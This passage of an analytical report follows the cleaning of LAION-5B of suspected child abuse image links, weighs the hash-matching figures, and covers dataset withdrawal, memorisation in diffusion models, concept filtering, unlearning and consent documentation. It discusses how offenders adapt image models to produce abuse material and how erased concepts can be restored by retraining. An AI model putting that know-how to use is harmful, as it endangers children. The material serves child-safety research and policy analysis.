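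An explicit picture that got neither tag was therefore left out of the search for children. Schuhmann reported a hand check of 3,456 samples, of which twelve were explicit. The tagging had caught four of these and missed eight, and it had wrongly tagged 73 harmless pictures, so its recall was a third and its precision about 5 per cent. Some of the eight may have had the "unsure" tag, since Schuhmann does not say how he counted it. Eight misses in 3,456 samples would mean about 950,000 untagged explicit pictures in a dataset of 413 million pairs, though with so few misses to go on, the true number could easily be half or double that.

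Schuhmann concluded that explicit pictures made up less than 1 per cent of the dataset and were therefore not an issue. That view is fair if the aim is to spare researchers from coming across such pictures unexpectedly, but it does not address the problem of child abuse images.

Thiel told Hendrix that some of LAION's keywords made little sense, because people who post abuse images do not describe them in legal terms and image models do not recognize those terms either. He attributed the failure to inexperience, telling Fortune (2023) that the builders seemed to be "AI enthusiasts who didn't have a ton of experience" with safety measures. But they knew that their filters might let some images through. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, had told a researcher in a chat that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’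 of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

### The withdrawal, and who heard first

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel published his report. LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and said, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of any abuse material. It also took down the derived datasets it could reach and urged everyone who held LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspected links. Few holders could have removed the links, because nobody could safely publish a list of them.

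LAION later complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although the Stanford researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. People who find a flaw in software normally warn its maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. LAION argued that Stanford should have done the same, and that the delay in telling it left the links available for longer.

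Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy of the report. This doesn't contradict LAION's account, since a journalist could have sent the copy. Stanford does not appear to have publicly answered the complaint. Thiel told Hendrix that the outsider who prompted the study had tried and failed to get anyone to act, but did not say whether that person had approached LAION.

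The complaint is partly justified. Thiel's team began work in September, and LAION withdrew the dataset almost as soon as it heard, so a private warning in October could have led LAION to withdraw it two months earlier. There was also a case for publicity, because a quiet withdrawal would not have reached the people who already had copies. Meanwhile, the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, which can ask the websites hosting the pictures to delete them. But Stanford could have done all this and still told LAION before it told the press.

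Thiel and LAION worked together afterwards. In February 2024, Thiel began sending LAION information about his findings, and LAION thanked him for the study when it announced the cleaned dataset that August.

### Matching without opening a link

Software compared the cryptographic hashes that LAION had computed in March 2023 with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the IWF, which covered known abuse images and the web addresses where these hotlines had found them. It deleted every entry that matched, so nobody at LAION had to open a link or look at a picture.

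The matching ran from February to April 2024. The IWF's first list of 1.5 million image hashes produced 11 matches, and a broader version of 2.2 million raised the total to 18. Only one of the 18 matches came from the hash of a web address.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
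| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, which is 625 more than the final total, because some links matched more than one list. The IWF's list matched only 18 links, so between 607 and 625 links must have matched both C3P's list and Thiel's.

The two hotlines' lists, with 16.2 million hashes between them, therefore matched at most 1,147 links. Thiel's 3,114 hashes accounted for the other 1,100 or so, nearly half of the links LAION removed. If LAION had gone to the hotlines without the Stanford study, the dataset it announced as cleaned would still have contained all of those links.

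### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on two different numbers: the links that led to pictures the IWF and C3P knew about in July 2024, and all the links in the original dataset that led to suspected child abuse images.

LAION's best argument for the first claim is that many of the matched links were probably dead. Even so, the claim holds only for exact copies of the pictures, because the matching could find only those.

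The second claim doesn't follow from the matching. LAION reasons that little can have escaped because the 16 million hashes cover everything the two hotlines knew of. But about 1,100 of the links it removed were on neither hotline's list in a form that LAION could match. Some of these may not have led to abuse images, since outside organisations had validated only 1,008 of Thiel's finds. The rest led to abuse images that the hotlines' exact hashes had missed, and there is no reason to think Thiel, who examined about half of one per cent of the dataset, had found every such image.

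LAION's own numbers allow a rough estimate of how many abuse links the dataset contained, based on the mark-and-recapture method ecologists use to count fish. About 36 per cent of the links that matched Thiel's list also matched C3P's. If C3P's list matched the same share of all the abuse links in the dataset, its 1,129 matches imply a total of about 3,100.

That figure is uncertain. The method assumes that a link on one list is no more likely than any other link to be on the second. But C3P had checked the links Thiel found and may have added some to its own list, which would make the estimate too low. If some of Thiel's suspected links led to legal pictures, the estimate is too high. It also leaves out any kind of picture that both lists were bound to miss, such as abuse that no hotline had seen. Still, the overlap is no evidence that 2,236 was the most the dataset could have held.

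At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, and LAION doesn't explain why. Websites may have re-saved some of the files between March 2023 and Thiel's search that autumn, which would have changed their hashes.

LAION did not list NCMEC among the organisations that supplied hashes, so NCMEC's list contributed only through Thiel's earlier use of it. The matching also stopped in 2024, so LAION would have to repeat it to catch pictures that the hotlines have listed since. That should be easy because LAION has the hashes of its own pictures.

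The total number of abuse images in LAION-5B remains unknown. LAION's safety recommendations are more cautious than its claim about the total. LAION concedes that the best available filters cannot guarantee protection from such material, and it urges anyone building a dataset from the web to get hash lists from the hotlines first.

LAION also proposes that the research community could share such lists openly if they also contained a vast number of irrelevant hashes. That would make it harder to use a list to find abuse images, but people who trade these images could still check their own files against the list.

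### What the two releases removed

Deleting 2,236 rows from a public table lets anyone with the old version identify them by comparing the two. Thiel told Hendrix that he had first hoped just to find the links and remove them. He then realised that hosting services keep a history of every change, so an update would in effect publish a list of abuse images. He concluded that the datasets needed a much larger change, such as removing all explicit pictures or all pictures of children.

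LAION chose to remove explicit pictures, and released two versions of the new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. For the "research" version, it removed entries with an unsafe score above 0.95 if their text also contained suspicious keywords, which child protection organisations had helped to choose. These entries numbered about 65 million, or 1.1 per cent of the dataset. For the "research-safe" version, it removed entries with a score above 0.45, which brought the total removed to about 176 million, or 3 per cent. Removing so many entries hid the known abuse links among tens of millions of other removed links.

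LAION removed about 29,000 entries from the first version, and about 79,000 from the second, for every link that matched a list. Almost all of these entries must have been legal. Thiel's guess allows for at most 16,000 abuse images in LAION-5B. Even if there were that many, and the narrower filter used for the first version caught them all, it would also have removed about 4,000 other images for each one.

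LAION says that losing these 176 million pictures doesn't significantly affect the dataset's scale, and training an image model on billions of pictures doesn't depend on any particular 3 per cent of them. Many of the discarded pictures that did not show children were still harmful. They must have included leaked and stolen pictures of adults, which the hotlines' lists do not cover. Removing those may have done more for people shown in non-consensual intimate imagery than anything else in the clean-up, although that was not the purpose and nobody knows how many such pictures were removed.

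The research version helps them much less. It still holds about 111 million entries that the research-safe version leaves out, including pictures with innocent captions that LAION's software rated as almost certainly explicit. The cut-off of 0.95 is also hard to justify. LAION says no abuse image it identified scored lower, yet its own log records that Thiel had sent hashes for 92 pictures that did. LAION could remove those by their hashes, but the filter would have let through similar pictures whose hashes were on no list.

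LAION also does not account for all of the reduction in the dataset's size. It says that Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion, but the removals it describes come to 176 million at most.

Anyone who wants either version must give their affiliation and agree to handle data that may contain explicit and disturbing pictures. Nothing has changed for the people shown in the dataset, except for the children whose photographs Human Rights Watch had reported. Human Rights Watch (2024) says that LAION removed "some children's photos". These were the ones that the group's researchers had happened to find, and LAION did not look for others.

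Thiel told the Associated Press that LAION had made significant improvements in the new version and that the next step was to withdraw the models trained on the old data, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

### Copies that LAION cannot reach

LAION argues that open datasets are safer than closed ones because anyone can inspect them and report what is wrong. Thiel's study supports this argument. Open datasets also let scientists repeat one another's experiments, which is impossible when a company keeps its training data to itself. But anyone can copy an open dataset, and its maker can't recall the copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory warned that such a dataset is hard to clean or stop from spreading when no central authority hosts the pictures.

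LAION offers people with old copies a way to clean them without downloading the new dataset in full. They compare their table with Re-LAION-5B's and delete every entry missing from the new one, along with the picture if they have it. They never learn which of the millions of deleted entries led to abuse images. The method is sensible, but it works only for people who hear about it and make the effort to use it.

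Deleting an abuse image from the website that hosts it has a wider effect, because the link then stops working in every copy of the table, including those whose owners don't know about Re-LAION-5B. But deletion doesn't affect pictures that people have already saved.

NudeNet's users had their own copies of the pictures. The dataset had been on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection sent the site a removal notice and announced in October 2025 that the abuse images it had identified were no longer available there. By then, anyone had been able to download them for six years. Removing the images from the site did not delete the copies people had already downloaded, and those people may not know that they need to check for them.

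MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from 2008, instead of cleaning it. In the summer of 2020, a reporter from The Register alerted the university to slurs among the labels, and MIT took the dataset offline within days. In a letter quoted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), the dataset's makers explained that the 32-by-32-pixel pictures were too small for people to recognise reliably, so even checking them by hand could not guarantee the removal of every offensive one. They promised not to put the dataset back online and asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies.

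*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed six well-known datasets that their makers had withdrawn or cut down, and found that only the makers of Tiny Images had told people to stop using it. Three disappeared from their websites without explanation. Microsoft had collected photographs of about 100,000 people for a face-recognition dataset called MS-Celeb-1M, and deleted it in 2019 after critics pointed out that many of those people were private individuals who had not consented. It told the *Financial Times* only that "the research challenge is over". Less than two months later, someone uploaded the dataset to Academic Torrents.

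Luccioni and colleagues found that Tiny Images was still circulating widely in industry and universities, despite the clear letter. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two smaller collections based on it, were also still in use, and nobody had systematically checked whether they shared its faults.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan measured the effect of withdrawing two datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC (surveillance footage from Duke University). The datasets' makers had withdrawn both in April 2019. The researchers sampled one in five of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. In the sampled papers from 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, which suggests about 270 and 365 uses among all the citing papers from that year.

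Some of those researchers had probably done their work before the withdrawal, since papers can take a year to appear. But the data was also easy to get. MS-Celeb-1M was still on two download sites, and five derived datasets contained its pictures. People also went on using DukeMTMC's footage, even though Peng and colleagues could not find the original dataset anywhere. They used two derived datasets, in which other researchers had cropped or labelled the footage.

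A later count, however, suggests that withdrawing a dataset may slowly reduce its use as people move to newer data. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub were using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 found by earlier researchers. Part of the fall could be an artefact of the search, which relied on the dataset's name and would have missed projects that used it under another name.

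*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that there was still no standard way to withdraw a dataset, and that withdrawn datasets often remained in use, even in peer-reviewed papers. It recommends putting a notice where people used to download the data, as the site Papers with Code did for Tiny Images. Luccioni and colleagues go further, calling for a public report on each withdrawal, a permanent identifier for every dataset, and a central register that researchers and reviewers can check. Such a register would help people who want to avoid withdrawn datasets, but it would not stop others from using them.

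LAION did better than most of these predecessors. It gave its reason, asked people to delete their copies, and published both a replacement and a way to clean old data. Some researchers have switched to the replacement, Re-LAION-5B. For example, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes new captions for some of its pictures.

Nobody knows how many people still use the original LAION-5B. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reports that developers still widely train image generators on LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of LAION-5B pictures that software rated as attractive. In 2023, LAION took down the derived datasets it could reach, and it says that new ones follow the stricter of its two filters, but a developer who saved LAION-Aesthetics in 2022 has the unfiltered version. Counting such copies from published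 papers would be difficult, because Peng and colleagues found that researchers often do not say clearly which version of a dataset they used.

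## Does removing images change a model already trained on them?

Deleting a picture from a dataset does not change models already trained on it. A trained image generator produces pictures from its weights, the numbers its developer adjusted during training, and deleting a row from LAION-5B's table does not alter those weights.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. In each training step, the software mixes a picture x with random noise ε to make a noisy version, x′ = √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, where a smaller a means more noise. The model predicts the noise from x′ and the caption, and the software adjusts the weights very slightly to reduce the error, ‖ε − prediction‖². It then adjusts the same weights for the next picture. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's description.

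*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) examines a version of Stable Diffusion with 890 million weights, trained on 160 million pictures. That is between five and six weights per picture, far too few to store every picture. Most pictures can change the weights only slightly, and those changes are mixed with the changes from millions of others. But a model can still store a few pictures almost completely.

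### How often models store copies

Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 training pictures with the most near-duplicates and had the model generate 500 pictures from each one's caption. Among the 175 million generated pictures, they found near-identical copies of 94 training pictures, or 109 including those they recognised by eye. In 58 per cent of the copied pictures, the main subject was a recognisable person.

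Stable Diffusion mostly copied pictures that occurred at least 100 times in its training data, though the researchers looked only at heavily repeated ones. In one part of Thiel's search of LAION-5B, the abuse images appeared up to eight times each. The model is therefore unlikely to have stored many of them, but nobody can lawfully check by trying to generate them.

Google's Imagen copied 23 of the 1,000 pictures repeated most often in its training set. Because the researchers tried only the top thousand, this rate isn't comparable with Stable Diffusion's 109 in 350,000. But Imagen also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such pictures. The researchers suspect that Imagen copied more because it was larger and had trained for longer on fewer pictures.

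Newer experiments support that explanation. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on different numbers of pictures and generated 500 pictures with each model.

| Pictures in the training set | Copies among 500 generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 in one run, 6 in another |
| 1,000, with three times as much training | 24 |
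| 2,000 | 0 |

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, explain why large datasets protect against copying. The training time a model needs to make good pictures does not depend on the size of the dataset, but the time before it starts to memorise grows in proportion to that size. With a large enough dataset, a developer can therefore stop training long before copying begins. Repetition weakens this protection, because a picture that occurs 100 times gets 100 times as much training as one that occurs once.

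Developers can make a model less likely to copy its training images by removing duplicates from the training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that exact copying is much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data, and treats Stable Diffusion 2.0 as one of them. Removing duplicates helps the people depicted even if nobody has asked for their consent.

Measuring what a model has stored is hard because a generated picture can resemble a training picture by chance. Majhi and Bagchi re-examined 61 pictures that a standard benchmark lists as memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4, comparing them with control pictures it had not memorised. They confirmed that 36 were memorised, with an expected share of false discoveries of at most 5 per cent. Using a version of the test that detects occasional copying, they confirmed 46. The model may have stored some of the others too, since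 failing the test does not prove that a picture is absent.

The type of model also matters. Autoregressive generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave three such models the beginnings of ImageNet pictures from their training data. One model completed 698 of them almost exactly, another 36 and the third 5. This method requires part of the original picture, so it is better for proving that a model has stored a known picture than for discovering unknown ones.

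Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, two newer families of open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and change the model.

### What one person's pictures contribute

A model can also produce a recognisable picture of someone without copying any photograph of them. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures this takes. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, counted their pictures in the training data, and generated 1,000 pictures of each person. Face-recognition software compared the generated faces with the real ones. Across people and artistic styles, recognisable imitation began somewhere between 200 and 600 training pictures.

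The researchers compared different people within existing models, because training new models with more or fewer pictures of the same person would have cost millions of dollars. They had to assume that one person's face is about as easy to learn as another's. Pictures of famous people also tend to have captions that name the person, while most private photographs do not.

Even so, the woman who went to the running club's dinner after telling her employer she was ill is far below that range. If the picture from the dinner is her only one online, nobody could generate her face by typing her name even if it stayed in the training data, and removing it would make no noticeable difference to what a model produces. That reduces the harm she can expect from training, but it doesn't show that she agreed to being included.

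Keeping a person's pictures out of the training data would not fully protect them. Someone with a few photographs of that person could adapt an open model to depict them, even if the original model was not trained on any. For a private person, this is a more serious threat than having one photograph among the billions in a training set.

### Why removing every abuse image is not enough

Image models can combine things they have learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no training picture showed the two together.

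American law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Even if a curator removed every abuse image from a dataset, a model trained on the remaining ordinary photographs of children and legal pornography could combine the two to produce new CSAM. For this reason, Thorn and other child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

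The abuse images are still worth removing because they record the abuse of real children and are illegal to hold. How much they add to a model's ability to produce such material is unknown, because the obvious experiment would require training one model with them and another without.

A developer who wants to remove the ability as well has to remove all pictures of children, all sexual content or all pictures of people from the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures with high unsafe scores, but other researchers later found that it could still produce explicit pictures. An earlier team removed all pictures of people and could not get its model to draw any. Few users would want a general image generator that can't draw people.

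### Filtering out every child

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (December 2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested what happens when a developer tries to remove all pictures of children. They presented the study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

They first compared more than twenty ways of detecting children, using about 12,000 hand-labelled pictures. Some methods estimated age from faces, some searched the captions, and others used AI models that answer questions about a picture. The best combination found 93.9 per cent of the children in one collection, but it also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children.

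The researchers used this combination to filter two datasets. In CC3M, which had about 2.3 million pictures, they estimate that it missed at least 9,800 pictures of children. In LAION-Face, which had about 34 million, it found only 87.3 per cent of the children and missed about 519,000 pictures of them. The filter removed more than a quarter of each dataset. Running a more accurate method on LAION-Face would have taken an estimated 11,920 days.

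The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of the data, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Testing the models for CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge whether the generated pictures showed one.

The researchers measured safety by how many attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. If r is 0.25, for example, ten attempts give a 94 per cent chance of success. A closed model, which users can reach only through its developer's service, would be safe only if users needed an enormous number of attempts.

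*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtered models required at most 12 attempts for a high chance of success, up to about ten more than unfiltered models. The filter also made the children in the resulting pictures look at least six years older. But further training on ordinary pictures of children undid most of the filter's effect, and could restore the missing ability even after a perfect filter. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

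Filtering also changed pictures that had nothing to do with abuse. The filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds. When asked to draw a mother, the unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby, but the filtered models drew a noticeably older woman without one.

The use of glasses as a stand-in for sexual content is the weakest part of the design. Models may find it easier or harder to combine children with glasses than with sexual content, and nobody can lawfully compare the two. The models were also much smaller in scale than commercial ones. The researchers expect filtering to do even less at a larger scale, since the same detection rate would leave more children in the data and a better model would learn more from them. This is plausible but untested. A closed service can also check requests and finished pictures, which may give it more protection than filtering alone.

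### Testing adapted models without generating pictures

Users often specialise an open model with an adapter, a small file of changes to its weights. Most adapters are harmless, such as those that imitate watercolours, but offenders make some to produce child sexual abuse material, including pictures of particular children. A website that hosts adapters cannot lawfully test a suspicious one by using it to generate illegal pictures.

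*Evaluation without Generation*, by researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, describes Gaussian probing, a method for testing an adapter without generating images. The software attaches the adapter to its base model, feeds in random noise and records how parts of the model respond at each step. It averages the responses to many random inputs into a list of numbers that describes how the adapter has changed the model. A simple classifier, trained on adapters of known types, then estimates whether someone made the adapter for abuse.

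Authorised organisations gave the researchers access to adapters specialised for CSAM. The researchers tested 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL, a later version, and 74 for FLUX, along with about 1,000 other adapters from the hosting site CivitAI. The method identified all 126 CSAM adapters. Its highest false-alarm rate was 4.21 per cent, for harmless FLUX adapters. For FLUX, the researchers used only 4 random inputs per adapter instead of 512, which may have made the result worse.

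In the MIT news story *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe calls the method 100 per cent accurate at identifying abuse adapters. That figure is recall, the share of abuse adapters the method caught, on a small sample. A test that misses 15 per cent of abuse adapters would still catch all 18 of those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 about once in twenty tries. The researchers say they do not claim near-perfect detection in deployment.

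False alarms would also be a problem on a large website. At a rate of 4.21 per cent, the method would wrongly flag about 4,200 of 100,000 harmless adapters, and reviewers could not resolve these cases by generating pictures. The method could still help a platform decide which uploads to hold back or investigate first.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested a simpler approach that doesn't run the model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction of an adapter's strongest change to the weights as a fingerprint of what the adapter learned. The study used only harmless adapters, trained on faces of children, young people and adults. On average, an adapter trained on one age group scored higher for that group than an adapter trained on another group 99.3 per cent of the time.

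Most adapters that draw children are harmless, so this result is a step towards detecting adapters made to produce abuse images, but it doesn't prove that the method can detect them. Neither method shows what an unadapted model can do, which the MIT researchers plan to study next.

### What someone who withdraws consent can get

Suppose the woman at the club dinner asks a developer to remove her picture from a model it has already trained. The only sure way is to train a new model without the picture. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training a large diffusion model in the millions of dollars, so a developer is unlikely to retrain a model for one person. It could more reasonably collect such requests and leave all those pictures out of its next model, though it would have to find every copy of her picture.

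Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, call retraining on selected data expensive and often ineffective, because models combine concepts. This is a good objection to using retraining to remove an ability, but it doesn't apply to a single withdrawn picture, which can't influence a model that never processed it. However, training a new model doesn't change the old one, which other people may go on using.

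Unlearning, which takes less computation than retraining, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) distinguishes methods that remove the influence of particular training data from those that remove a whole concept, such as nudity or a celebrity's likeness. Removing a likeness might help a celebrity, but the model has probably learned no concept of the woman from the running club, so she needs the influence of her particular picture removed.

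Most of the recent evidence concerns removing concepts. Mansi and colleagues built a common test for twelve techniques on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that successfully removing nudity made picture quality considerably worse. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, similarly found that methods that removed nudity thoroughly often damaged the model's ability to count objects, place them correctly or give each the right colour, while gentler methods often failed to remove nudity reliably.

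The removal may not last either. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary further training can weaken or reverse it, even when the training is unrelated to the removed concept. They propose testing whether a removal survives such training, and offer a removal method that they find holds up better. A developer can run this test before releasing an open model, but cannot control what people do to it afterwards.

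One likely reason is that unlearning often hides information without deleting it. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) examined twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers and could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information with most of them. This evidence is indirect because classifiers don't generate images, but it fits what Li and colleagues found.

Some techniques steer the model while it generates images, without changing its weights. They can help the few people whose photographs a model has stored. Majhi and Bagchi tested three such measures against exact copying in Stable Diffusion and found that between two-thirds and all of the confirmed copies were no longer detectable. But the stored information remains in the weights, so these measures protect people only while whoever runs the model keeps them switched on.

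To remove one picture's influence from a trained model, a developer typically needs the picture itself, because unlearning methods treat the data to be forgotten differently from the rest. A person who wants their photograph removed would therefore have to let the company use it once more. For abuse images, the developer would need material that it may not lawfully hold.

She would also struggle to check the result. Researchers have tests that estimate whether a picture was in a model's training data. When Kowalczuk and colleagues set their tests to wrongly flag 1 per cent of pictures from outside the training data, their best test on an autoregressive model recognised 94.57 per cent of its training pictures. Comparable tests on diffusion models recognised only 6.38 per cent. If such a test doesn't find her picture after unlearning, that is weak evidence that unlearning worked, because the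 test might well have missed the picture before.

A company can instead withdraw the whole model. In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, shortly before LAION released its cleaned dataset. The Associated Press reported that Runway called this a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. Thiel had urged companies to withdraw models trained on the old data, but Runway did not give that as its reason.

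Withdrawing a model, like withdrawing a dataset, does not delete the copies people already have. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 adapters on a large hosting platform in 2026 and found that 4 per cent, about 2,500, were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some of these may be older than the withdrawal, so the number does not measure new use. They also trained 957 adapters on the model for their own experiments. For someone who withdraws consent, Runway's decision to withdraw the model meant at most that fewer new people would download a model trained on her picture.

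Regulators can go further and order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software. The Commission alleged that Everalbum had misled people about its use of face recognition and had kept photographs after customers closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and the models it had developed from customers' pictures.

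An order to delete the model takes away what the company gained from the pictures, which deleting only the pictures would not do. It can also help people who never complained, including friends and relatives in a customer's photographs. But one person cannot obtain the order by withdrawing consent alone, because a regulator or court has to find legal grounds for it and decide that deletion is proportionate. The order works best when the company holds the only copies of the model. If the developer of an open image generator received one, that company could have to stop using the model, but thousands of other people might still have the weights.

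## How is consent documented where it is required?

Withdrawing consent has little effect once a developer has trained a model on a picture, so it is better to check for consent before anyone uses the picture. People check in at least three settings. Some research groups pay volunteers for pictures and have them sign consent forms. Stock libraries, which license ready-made photographs to advertisers and publishers, ask for a form signed by the people shown. Pornography businesses keep records about performers because American law and the payment card companies require it. In each setting, the paperwork can be complete even if the person did not validly consent.

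### Sony's volunteers

Sony AI, the electronics company's research division, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025. It holds 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers use it to test whether software that detects faces or body poses works equally well for different groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares FHIBE with 27 other datasets and identifies only four whose makers mention obtaining consent. The researchers call FHIBE's consent uniquely robust, which is a judgment of their own work, but they also report its failures in unusual detail.

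Sony found its participants through data vendors, companies that recruit people online for small paid tasks. Participants had to be adults and to pass a short English test, since all the project's documents were in English. Sony told the vendors not to reward people for recruiting others and to limit any help with signing up to technical support, so that nobody would feel pressured or rushed.

Sony also excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, according to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. It probably did so to avoid legal risk, since Illinois, Texas and Washington have specific laws on biometric data. If so, Sony did not want to rely on its consent forms under some of America's strictest privacy rules, even though every participant had signed one.

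Before signing, participants learned that their pictures would be public, that Sony would not publish their names, and roughly what they would earn. Sony also had the vendors warn them that strangers might misuse the pictures for deepfakes or fake dating profiles. The form then asked for permission to share images of their face and body, to use the images for the purposes described, and to send them to countries with weaker privacy protection.

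FHIBE has the most carefully documented consent in the field, but that consent covers testing models and almost no training. The participants did not agree to help build an image generator, and Sony's terms forbid anyone to train AI on the dataset, except for tools that detect or reduce bias.

Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median participant earned 12 times that. Participants keep the money if they later withdraw, so nobody has to stay in the dataset for financial reasons.

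Each photograph could show one or two participants, and each of them had to sign. If anyone else was visible, software painted over their whole body with generated background. The running club's dinner photograph, for example, would show at most two people at an otherwise empty table. The software also painted over number plates, bank cards and similar details. About a tenth of the pictures needed some repainting, and staff checked the results by eye. Xiang and colleagues preferred this to blurring faces, because a tattoo or birthmark can identify someone whose face is hidden. The software Sony used was a version of Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on images of millions of people who had not consented.

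A participant can ask Sony to delete some or all of their data at any time. Sony confirms who is asking and aims to act within 30 days. It then publishes a new version of the dataset, with a similar picture in place of the old one where possible, and emails everyone who downloaded the previous version to tell them to delete it. Sony can contact these users because they must register, whereas LAION had no list of the people who held LAION-5B. Sony still depends on users to delete their copies. Participants also accepted that withdrawal would not affect software or publications others had already derived from their pictures.

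Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and published just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost roughly $450,000 more. The total comes to about $74 per published picture, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at various times over two to three years. For each picture Sony published, LAION-5B has 567,000 links and CommonPool has 1.2 million pairs.

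### Who signed the form?

Sony first rejected 6,868 of the pictures for poor quality or not meeting its specifications. Of the 21,835 that remained, it rejected 5,855, more than a quarter, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. Professional vendors working from detailed instructions had supplied these pictures and had already checked the forms.

A form can also be complete and correct but signed by the wrong person. Anyone could copy a stranger's photographs from the web, submit them as their own and collect the fee. Comparing each face with an identity document would have caught many such cases, but Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* explains that Sony did not ask for documents such as driving licences in order to protect participants' privacy.

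Instead, the researchers searched the web for copies of the pictures and looked for contradictions, such as a landmark that wasn't in the place the participant had reported. They removed 3,848 pictures of 1,718 people, nearly as many people as the finished dataset contains. Some of those people were probably genuine, because people often post photographs of themselves, and the researchers discarded all of a person's pictures if the automated search found one of them online.

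To estimate what they had missed, they searched by hand for a random sample of 400 of the 2,017 people who were left. They found 14 online (3.5 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points) and removed them, but could not search as thoroughly for the other 1,617. At the same rate, about 55 of those people would also have turned up online. The true number of stolen identities could be lower, because not everyone found online would be a victim of theft, or higher, because a picture stolen from someone's phone might not be online at all. Hardly anyone else who collects consent forms has published an estimate of how many might be false.

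Xiang and colleagues suspect that their ethical choices made fraud more attractive. Vendors offered more money for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, and the pictures the researchers removed were more likely to show older people. The promise of at least the local minimum wage may also have led some people to claim they lived in richer countries. Participants could submit old photographs, which made the dataset more varied but also made it easier for them to pass off someone else's photographs as their own.

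Meta's two Casual Conversations datasets, also made for testing AI systems, are less exposed to this kind of theft because they consist of new video recordings. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, in which paid actors talk about various topics. In the second, participants answer one of five set questions or read a paragraph from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, according to Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023). A fraudster would have trouble finding an existing video of a stranger doing either.

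| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations | Casual Conversations v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
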